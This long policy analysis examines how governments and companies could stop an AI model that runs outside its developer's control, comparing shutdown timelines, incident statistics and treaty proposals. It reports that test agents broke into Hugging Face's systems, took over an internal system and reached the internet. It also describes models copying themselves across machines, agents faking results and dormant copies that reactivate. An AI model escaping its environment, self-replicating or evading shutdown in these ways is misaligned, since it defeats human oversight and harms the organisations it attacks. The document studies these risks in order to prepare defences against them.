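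Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being and called for changes to American law, eNCA reports. It was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A criminal case looked weak. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by eNCA, thought prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, and a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A negligence claim is more promising, and Calo expects later victims to find it easier to prove that a company should have foreseen such an attack.

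OpenAI needed nine days after learning that its own models were responsible to find the remaining copies in use. By 23 July staff had locked the weights and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model, which had been getting little traffic. These staff had full access to the company's systems and strong reason to search thoroughly. An expert searching a thief's machines for a court would have to work without that access or the help of willing staff.

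### Case A: a developer's own service

When a developer serves its own model from a foreign cloud company, it takes almost no time to identify who is responsible and locate the host. The developer's name is on the service, and the developer can switch the model off without anyone else finding the server. Problems can also be detected quickly. Amazon reported a weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards two days after the model became public. The government's June 2026 directive reached Anthropic about a day later, and users lost access within five hours of that.

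Other regulators have acted about as fast when they had a clear power to use. Perez gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which China grounded on 11 March 2019, the day after the second fatal crash. The European regulator grounded it on 12 March and the American one on 13 March. None of them waited for investigators to establish the cause. Italy's order against DeepSeek took two days.

A court can take much longer. Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September and still had no ruling more than six weeks later. Obtaining the order is therefore the deciding step in Case A. If a government has authority over a developer that has something to lose by disobeying, the model can be offline within a day or two. Without that leverage, an order may stop the service in only one country, as Italy's did.

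Checking for copies matters less in Case A because the developer isn't hiding any. If a government wanted the weights deleted, it might have to allow months for that. Perez notes that the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its models and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

### Case B: a stolen copy on a rented server

In Case B, the developer knows which host is running its stolen weights, and the host's country is willing to help. Identifying the thief could take a long time. Microsoft named four alleged members of Storm-2139 seven months after it noticed the misuse of its AI service. But the host can freeze the server before anyone identifies the thief.

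With help from local prosecutors, officials might seize the server within days, as Estonia did with the Coreflood servers. Seizing it would also serve the order and halt the model. An ordinary request for mutual legal assistance would take 6 to 24 months.

A notice to the host could be faster than either, but the general rules for hosts set no deadline in hours. American law sets one for intimate images shared without consent. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, as Perez describes it, a platform has 48 hours to remove such an image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A similar rule for weights would be useful, though it would not cover a copy in which the thief had changed even one number.

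Even a fast order comes too late if detection is slow. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert of 19 July, and a thief may need only 13 minutes to send a large model elsewhere. The outcome in Case B therefore depends on how soon the developer notices the theft. A freeze might contain it while the file is still moving, but a few days later a freeze may stop only one of several copies. Hugging Face detected its intruders quickly, but they were attacking its systems, and a thief who only copies a file may be much harder to notice.

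The host's records may show where the server sent large amounts of data. If a terabyte went to another country that cooperates, the developer has to start the legal process again there. If it went to a country that refuses to help, the developer has a problem much like Case C.

### Case C: copies on scattered machines

When copies run in several uncooperative states and nobody can identify an operator, the hardest step is finding the machines. Barnett and colleagues graded the available tools in 2025 and saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. But they gave their lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype existed, to chips that report their own location and to monitoring consumer computers. So a government with enough foreign cooperation could find the big clusters, but could not learn what is running on a home gaming computer.

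Scanning the internet helps a little, because it gives an investigator somewhere to start. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a program that lets people run open models on their own hardware. Over 293 days, researchers found 175,000 of these machines in 130 countries. They belonged to 4,032 separate networks, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, and 23,000 of the machines, about 13%, accounted for most of the activity. Most of the owners were presumably doing nothing wrong, though, and someone hiding a stolen model would block connections from outside.

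Copies may also move while investigators are looking for them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test in which a small open model copied itself across four machines on three continents, and warns that no single off switch would stop such a spread. Even for Emotet, a conventional botnet, the German investigation took nearly two and a half years to reach a takedown, and the operators had rebuilt the network ten months later.

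Even if the authorities find some of the copies, a court order has to name someone who can obey it, and there may be no such person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once agents can copy themselves and obtain computing power, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere, although the agents' actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. That organisation could then be responsible but unable to comply with the order. American courts generally accept a genuine inability to comply as a defence to civil contempt.

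Naming the model itself as the defendant doesn't help, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It isn't even clear how many defendants there would be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives many reasons to think that the copies of a model's weights don't all make up one agent. The A-corp, the legal entity the paper proposes, would govern an agent's copies as long as they stay inside it. The copies in Case C are running outside anyone's control, so they would probably be outside the A-corp too.

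The remaining option is the hosts, any of which could switch off its own machine in minutes, even if the model resisted. Perez points out that a model can act only through the ordinary software that runs it, so closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. But a foreign court can't force a host to do this, and the host's own government won't. Such efforts can go on for years without result, as Germany's eight years of notices to Gab show.

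The remaining options are drastic. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. Either could easily harm hospitals more than the model would.

### The three timelines

All times in the table are estimates. The event behind each one is in brackets.

| Step | Case A: developer's own service | Case B: stolen copy, helpful state | Case C: scattered copies, no known operator |
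|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 days (Fable 5) | Hours to 11 days (Hugging Face, OpenAI) | Hours to 11 days for the first copy (Hugging Face, OpenAI) |
| Attribution | Immediate (Fable 5) | 4 days to 7 months, but can wait (Hugging Face, Storm-2139) | 4 days if a developer recognises its model (Hugging Face), otherwise perhaps never |
| Locating the host | Not needed (Fable 5) | Already known | About 2.5 years, and probably incomplete (Emotet) |
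| Obtaining an order | 1 day to more than 6 weeks (June directive, Florida) | Days to 24 months (Coreflood, MLA requests) | 6 to 24 months for each state that answers (MLA requests) |
| Serving it | Same day (June directive) | Same day, through seizure (Coreflood) | No result after 8 years (Gab) |
| Halting inference | 5 hours (June directive) | Same day, through seizure (Coreflood) | About 5 months for willing states (PlugX), otherwise perhaps never |
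| Checking for copies | 9 to 90 days (OpenAI, Everalbum) | At least 9 days, with no certain end (OpenAI) | No certain end; a return after 10 months is possible (Emotet) |
| **Deciding step** | **Obtaining the order** | **Detection** | **Locating the hosts** |

The quickest route would halt the model about a day after the first warning in Case A and about a week after it in Case B. For Case C, the precedents provide no date by which every copy would have stopped. Removing the weights would also be harder than the PlugX figure suggests, because they lack PlugX's built-in delete command.

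### How often anyone stops a harmful system

These precedents make the law look more effective than it is, because in most of them somebody was eventually able to act. Perez examined a much wider set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez then excluded the incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%.

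Of the other 241 incidents, 76 ended when companies or other private institutions withdrew the system, 58 when government agencies ordered a stop, and 41 when courts did. Platforms and cloud companies cut the system off in another 34, and an automatic technical cut-off worked in only 32. Just 13 of the court orders rested on private-law claims such as contract, the kind a developer would bring against a thief.

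The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most incidents had no stop and two coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for the question of what stopped the system, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%:

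(0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46.

The models agreed in 60% of incidents on whether a stop would have been feasible, and kappa was only 0.32. Perez resolved disagreements using a preregistered procedure, and also reviewed 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, changing the answer in five. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but coding errors would have to be very large to bring the 80% figure below half.

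A bigger problem is that the database contains only publicly reported incidents. A company that quietly stops a system before it does harm may never appear in it, so the true share of dangerous systems that nobody stops could be well below 80%. Many entries also concern deepfakes or false information, where the harm may be complete before anyone can intervene. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agents, a category that includes self-driving cars, and only two involved a system that resisted being stopped, one of them a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones,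 which would give later studies better evidence.

The study is more useful for understanding why nobody stopped the system. In 632 incidents, a way to stop it was possible in principle but did not exist. Perez found that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. Part of this difference comes from counting deepfakes and similar content as legal failures. Among incidents involving agents, the pattern reversed, with technology missing in 30 and legal authority in five. These numbers are small, but they fit Case C, where a new legal power would achieve little unless someone could also find and reach the machines.

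### When companies cooperate without an order

The speed of the law may matter less when companies cooperate quickly, as the Hugging Face intrusion suggests. Hugging Face acted before anyone could have named a defendant, and OpenAI (2026) describes the two companies investigating the attack together afterwards. Neither company needed a court order. In Perez's data, private institutions, platforms and cloud companies account for 110 of the 241 stops, compared with 99 for agencies and courts. In Case B, a host can also act faster than a judge by enforcing its own terms of service.

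But the thief in Case B and the indifferent hosts in Case C would not cooperate voluntarily. Even with willing parties, voluntary cooperation tends to work best when backed by the threat of legal action. Companies that respond quickly to a warning like Hugging Face's do so partly because ignoring it would risk lawsuits and new regulation.

A willing company can also misjudge the danger. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to the agents, which were already using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. They took the system offline and added new restrictions, but testing resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.

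A regulator with power to halt the tests might have been more cautious if it had known about the alerts, but no outsider appears to have known about them at the time. A faster court or a stronger stop order would therefore have made no difference without a duty to report such warnings.

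## Proposed international arrangements

No treaty in force appears to oblige one country to shut down an AI model at another's request. Proposals range from a duty to warn other governments to a system of foreign inspectors monitoring almost every large cluster of AI chips. The modest proposals depend on host states being willing to help, and the most ambitious ones need the United States and China to run them together.

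### Warning other governments and asking for help

The obvious model is the pair of conventions on nuclear accidents that governments adopted through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after the Chernobyl disaster. When a reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public statement for more than two days, and Sweden discovered the accident through radiation alarms at one of its own power stations. Both conventions were adopted by the end of September. Under the first, if an accident may affect other countries, the state must promptly tell them what happened, when and where. It must also keep a contact point available at any hour. The second lets a state ask for foreign experts and equipment. A state that receives such a request must quickly decide whether it can help, but may decline. The requesting state normally directs the work on its own soil.

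An international agreement on AI incidents would require a state to warn others once it learned that a dangerous model was running outside its developer's control. The warning could include a fingerprint of the model file, the network addresses involved and any known way to stop the model. A country with few specialists could then invite foreign experts to work on the server.

In Case B, a warning could reach the host state within minutes, but it wouldn't stop the model. The host state could then no longer claim that it didn't know about the server, which matters for due diligence. In Case C, a warning would give every government a chance to look for copies on its own territory, though uncooperative governments could ignore it.

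Such a convention would need to be backed by reporting duties for companies, because a government can only pass on what it knows. Perez sets out the existing deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, and will have 72 hours in New York from January 2027. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident. Neither American law specifies what the receiving agency should do with a report. A convention could require the government to forward it to the countries at risk.

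Caio Vieira Machado, George Gor and Omer Bilgin of The Future Society, a research group, made a related proposal in 2026. According to Perez, they call existing monitoring "reactive by design" and want to give the bodies that would have to respond to an incident a legal right to the data. The United Nations already has a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents, which it has kept since May 2024 and which is voluntary to join.

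The main objection to the convention is that governments will stay silent when a warning would embarrass them. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident to the IAEA. Neighbouring countries couldn't detect stolen weights this way, so staying silent would be even easier. The best reply is that a government usually wants help when one of its own companies has lost its weights. The convention would work worst when the government itself had lost control of a secret model. A warning could also show foreign spies where to find a valuable model, but a government could manage this risk by sending the server's address only to the host state and a vaguer alert to everyone else.

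### Recognising another country's stop order

A warning leaves the host state free to do nothing. Under mutual recognition, one country's authorities would have to carry out another's order without deciding the whole case again. The EU already does this with orders freezing criminal property. The EU AI Act has a similar rule, as Perez notes. If the Commission finds that one member state was justified in acting against a system that breaks the Act, all other member states must restrict the system too. If the system is dangerous but complies with the Act, the Commission rules only on the first state's measure and may propose others.

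The AI Act's procedure is too slow for an emergency, because other governments and the Commission have three months to object before a national measure automatically counts as justified. A treaty on models that are still running would have to work within hours, so it could probably authorize only a temporary freeze, and only for conduct that nearly every country punishes, such as breaking into hospital computers. The freeze could lapse after three days unless a local judge extended it.

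In Case B, if the host were in Texas, a French judge's order would go straight to an American duty officer. An American judge would probably still have to approve any seizure, but the treaty could set the evidence form in advance and put a judge on call. In Case C, recognition would apply only to the copies in member states.

Critics would object that a treaty like this gives foreign courts power over local businesses. The Russian judgment against Google shows why a government might hesitate to commit to enforcing foreign orders. Supporters can reply that the treaty would cover a short list of crimes and let a state refuse an order that violated its basic principles. But an unwilling host state could use any ground for refusal as an excuse, so mutual recognition would mostly speed up cooperation between countries that already trust each other's courts.

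### Emergency powers over infrastructure

Even a willing host state may have no legal power to make a cloud company switch off a customer's model immediately. Perez proposes two layers of national legislation, one to make sure somebody can stop a dangerous system and another to limit the damage when attempts to stop it fail.

Perez lists six places to interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops the model from answering, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If a host shuts down the program's server, somebody can restart the program elsewhere. Perez would therefore require each company that controls one of these points to keep the ability to stop the system there, and would have all of them agree on a plan before anyone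 deploys the agent.

To prevent serious and imminent harm, the responsible agency could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a specified activity. The agency would have to give its reasons, limit disruption for other customers and state the conditions for resuming the activity. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Anyone affected could get a prompt review.

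Companies would also have to check that a stop command was genuine. Otherwise an attacker could shut down a hospital's systems by impersonating a regulator. Perez wants this check to run separately from the agent, which should not influence whether a valid order applies to it.

The second layer assumes that some stops will fail. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service, such as triage or basic payments, going without AI. Some irreversible actions, such as bank transfers, would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could cancel them. Institutions would keep copies of essential records where no agent could alter them.

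In Case B, the emergency power has a big advantage over a trade secret claim, since the agency could act without knowing who the thief was or proving who owned the weights. But it couldn't act on the theft alone, because a stolen model that only answers customers' questions doesn't threaten serious and imminent harm. In Case C, the states that matter would have to pass the law, and uncooperative states have little reason to. The second layer is more useful there, because a hospital that can work without its network is safer even if nobody finds the copies.

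The requirements of specific targets, short duration and quick review largely address an objection cloud companies might raise, that one order could take thousands of innocent customers offline. A harder problem is that a single agent may depend on companies in several countries, and no national agency can command them all. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together against it voluntarily, and one participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

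### Treaties with a duty to shut down computing facilities

Some proposals would include shutdown powers in a treaty that limits AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

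The MIRI draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To enforce these limits, member states would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 AI chips into facilities declared to an international technical body. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would supervise that body.

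The draft contains several shutdown duties:

- A state that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval.
- If the technical body can't tell whether chips are doing something forbidden, their owner must power them off while inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off.
- Chips may carry a remote off-switch, which the executive council could use when it can't verify compliance.

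The limit of 16 chips follows from simple arithmetic. With efficient use, an H100 performs about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so a cluster of 16 would reach the lower threshold after:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days.

Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model but would find it impractical to train a large one.

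The same limit does much less to stop a thief from running a finished model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the one-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. A criminal group or a small state could easily afford one, and under the draft nobody would have to declare it.

In Case B, the thief's server is probably in a large commercial data centre that inspectors would already be watching, so it would be easier to find and switch off. But the draft generally allows existing models to keep running, so the host state would have no clear duty to stop this one unless it counted as a superintelligence. In Case C, the treaty would help with copies in declared facilities but not with those on small private clusters. The draft would be far more useful for recovery if another article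 required members to power off any declared machine running a stolen or uncontrolled model. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they think controls on running models would be more invasive.

The technology for large sites is mostly ready. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to data-centre restrictions such as off-switches for chips. They judge that gathering the chips into declared facilities would take significant work, and that there are no working prototypes yet of chips that enforce limits by themselves. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but may find it quite difficult to locate one with fewer than 100. A new legal duty would therefore be most effective at large data centres.

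A common objection is that such a treaty would help authoritarian governments, because it centralises AI hardware, monitors what people run on it and tracks researchers. Its proponents accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty a handful of people could control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, international control and transparency. This reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is close. A permanent inspection system with a veto for Washington and Beijing is out of proportion to the ordinary theft of a model.

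The proposal also acknowledges that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist, and suggests starting with transparency measures and building up to it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes shutdowns across several jurisdictions among its responses to the most serious accidents. Governments would prepare these shutdowns in advance as circuit breakers, much like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. The paper doesn't address the geopolitics, but acknowledges that responders would either need states to coordinate or have to violate other countries' sovereignty.

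### AI systems built to follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes designing governments' AI agents to obey treaties. An agent would carry out its government's instructions unless an action would breach a particular treaty, in which case it would refuse. The idea extends methods that AI companies already use to train models to follow written principles. Scale AI, for example, has marketed a military model called Defense Llama as trained partly on the laws of war.

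The paper would attribute an AI agent's actions to the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the rules on state responsibility. It rejects legal personhood for agents as unnecessary and possibly harmful. An agent could interpret a treaty under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or the treaty could set its own rules and create a tribunal for disputes.

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it would not directly affect the thief's model in Case B or the ownerless copies in Case C. It is more useful when a government sends an agent to disable the copies. A treaty-following agent could refuse to enter a server in a country that hadn't consented, or refuse to delete the weights before preserving evidence. This would reduce the danger Buchan describes, in which a state's software spreads and causes harm that nobody ordered.

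The paper recognises that an agent that follows the text of a treaty may also find loopholes in it. Verification is another difficulty. The proposal appeals to a rival state because the state could check an agent's design instead of monitoring every instruction the agent receives. But the rival also has to know that the agent it checked is the one in use. A hash of the file would settle this if the government gave a foreign inspector access to its military computers, but much of the proposal's purpose was to avoid that kind of inspection.

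### What governments and companies have agreed

None of the main international texts on AI appears to contain a duty to shut down a model at another country's request.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is not an agreement between states. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Perez, each company should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee. The text leaves open whether to turn these steps into law later.

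The Accord has no provision for halting a model, at home or abroad. It could still help indirectly, because an auditor might notice a theft or a warning sign that the company had missed.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) outlines a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree in 2027. The compact has four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report in September that the prime minister would present Britain as an honest broker.

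The first aim could become a duty to maintain shutdown powers, and the second could become a notification system. So far the outline contains neither, and it doesn't cover what one country should do when another asks for help. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so a British power to stop a running model may have to wait too.

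Older international texts provide no stronger powers. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers made a non-binding promise to hold back models in some circumstances. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires the states that join it to consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights, but it doesn't let one state demand a shutdown in another. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence but doesn't prescribe policy, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can issue orders.

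U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement rules out one especially dangerous use of AI but doesn't help recover a model. In 2025, Scher and colleagues recommended an AI hotline between the two governments. No published agreement between the two countries appears to require either one to stop a model at the other's request.

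AI companies and their staff have mostly proposed controls on how fast AI develops. Perez describes a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading developers called for an international ability to pace AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints, under which companies would agree not to pass a defined level of capability until they had met stated conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal on the same day. A slower pace might leave more time to improve security, but it wouldn't stop an already stolen copy.

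### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Every proposal that allows a forced shutdown needs someone to decide when one is justified. In the MIRI draft, this is mostly the executive council, which acts by consensus. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Each country would run its own intelligence effort to compensate. The arrangement reflects the power both countries hold, but it works badly if one of them is hiding the model.

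Perez worries more about evidence. Developers usually know the most about their models and have the most to lose from a shutdown. Perez would give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and dispute the developer's findings. If a business using a system reported credible signs of danger, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

Cases B and C are easier in this respect than a dispute about what a new model might do. If a server is breaking into hospital networks, investigators can read the logs instead of having to make predictions. A treaty limited to attacks in progress would leave out many serious risks, but governments would not have to agree on whether a model is too capable, which is the question they are least likely to settle in a few hours.

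A treaty that defined "dangerous" narrowly would be harder to misuse. If the definition included false information or threats to public order, a government could demand the shutdown of a model that its exiled critics used. If it included vaguely defined threats to national security, a government could use the treaty to take a rival's successful product offline. A host state should be able to refuse political requests, and it might publish every request after a delay so that others could see who was abusing the system.

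### Proof without revealing secrets

A developer may have to show its weights to someone else to prove theft, and a government that traced an attack may have to reveal its surveillance methods. The MIRI draft addresses a version of this problem by limiting what inspectors can take and report. They could review training data and code on site but not remove any storage device, and would report only what bears on the treaty.

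A similar method could work for stolen weights. An examiner whom both states trust could compare the suspected copy with the original on an isolated machine and report only how closely they match. This would take longer than checking a hash but could work even if the thief had altered the file. For an emergency freeze, logs of the attack should be enough, and the comparison can wait until the server is offline. A state that doesn't trust any examiner will refuse, and Case C may involve several such states.

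### Countries that stay outside

A thief can move a model to a country that hasn't joined the agreement. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would deny AI chips to non-members and let members use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a dangerous project. A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install off-switches in each other's facilities.

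Denying a country chips could seriously delay its training of a frontier model, which takes thousands of them. It would do little against a haven for stolen models, which might need only 16 chips and may already have them. Using force would raise the same legal problems as any other attack on a foreign data centre. A treaty can declare that its members won't treat such an attack as aggression, as the MIRI draft does, but it can't take away the rights of a state that never signed. The MIRI draft also acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and that sanctions didn't stop its weapons programme.

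A state might be more willing to join a narrow treaty on warnings and temporary freezes than a broad one, because it would give up much less and would gain help against attacks on its own hospitals. The treaty would reduce, but not eliminate, the number of countries where thieves could safely host a stolen model.

### Wrongful shutdowns and compensation

Officials will sometimes stop the wrong server. Whether a freeze is worth the risk depends on three quantities: the probability p that the complaint is right, the harm H that the freeze would prevent, and the cost C of freezing an innocent customer. On average the freeze does more good than harm if:

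p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + H).

A treaty should demand much less proof for freezing a model than for deleting it. In an invented example, an attack would cause $97 million of damage and a three-day freeze would cost an innocent business $3 million. The freeze is then worthwhile if the complaint has more than a 3% chance of being right. If deletion would destroy an innocent business worth $97 million, it is worthwhile only if the complaint has a better than even chance of being right.

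A state may request a freeze too readily if a foreign company bears the cost. Under the nuclear assistance convention, unless the states agree otherwise, the country that asks for help generally has to handle claims for damage on its territory and can't sue the helpers, except over wilful misconduct. An AI treaty could extend this principle by making the requesting state compensate the host and its customers for a mistaken freeze, including one abroad. That would discourage careless and malicious requests, but it could also discourage a poor country with a real emergency, so a common fund should probably cover honest mistakes.

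### Conditions for restarting

In Case A, a lawful business may depend on how a shutdown ends, though most discussion concerns how to start one. When the US government lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, there was no published standard for what the company had to fix first. Perez proposes that every order specify the conditions for restarting and who certifies that the company has met them.

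The proposals differ on what happens if the responsible body does not act. Under Perez's emergency order, the shutdown ends unless the agency renews it, while under the MIRI draft a halted training run stays halted until the technical body approves it. Perez's rule suits an identifiable business, which a slow or overcautious agency could otherwise keep closed indefinitely. The same rule would be dangerous for a model that nobody controls, because its copies could start running again when the deadline passed.

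*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices that reactivate once responders relax their restrictions, so it recommends eliminating the threat before relaxing them. In Case B, a host could preserve a sealed copy of the disk, wipe the machine and return it to service. In Case C, no examiner could certify that every copy was gone, so governments would have to decide how long to keep networks or data centres closed. At some point, the closures would probably do more harm than the remaining risk.
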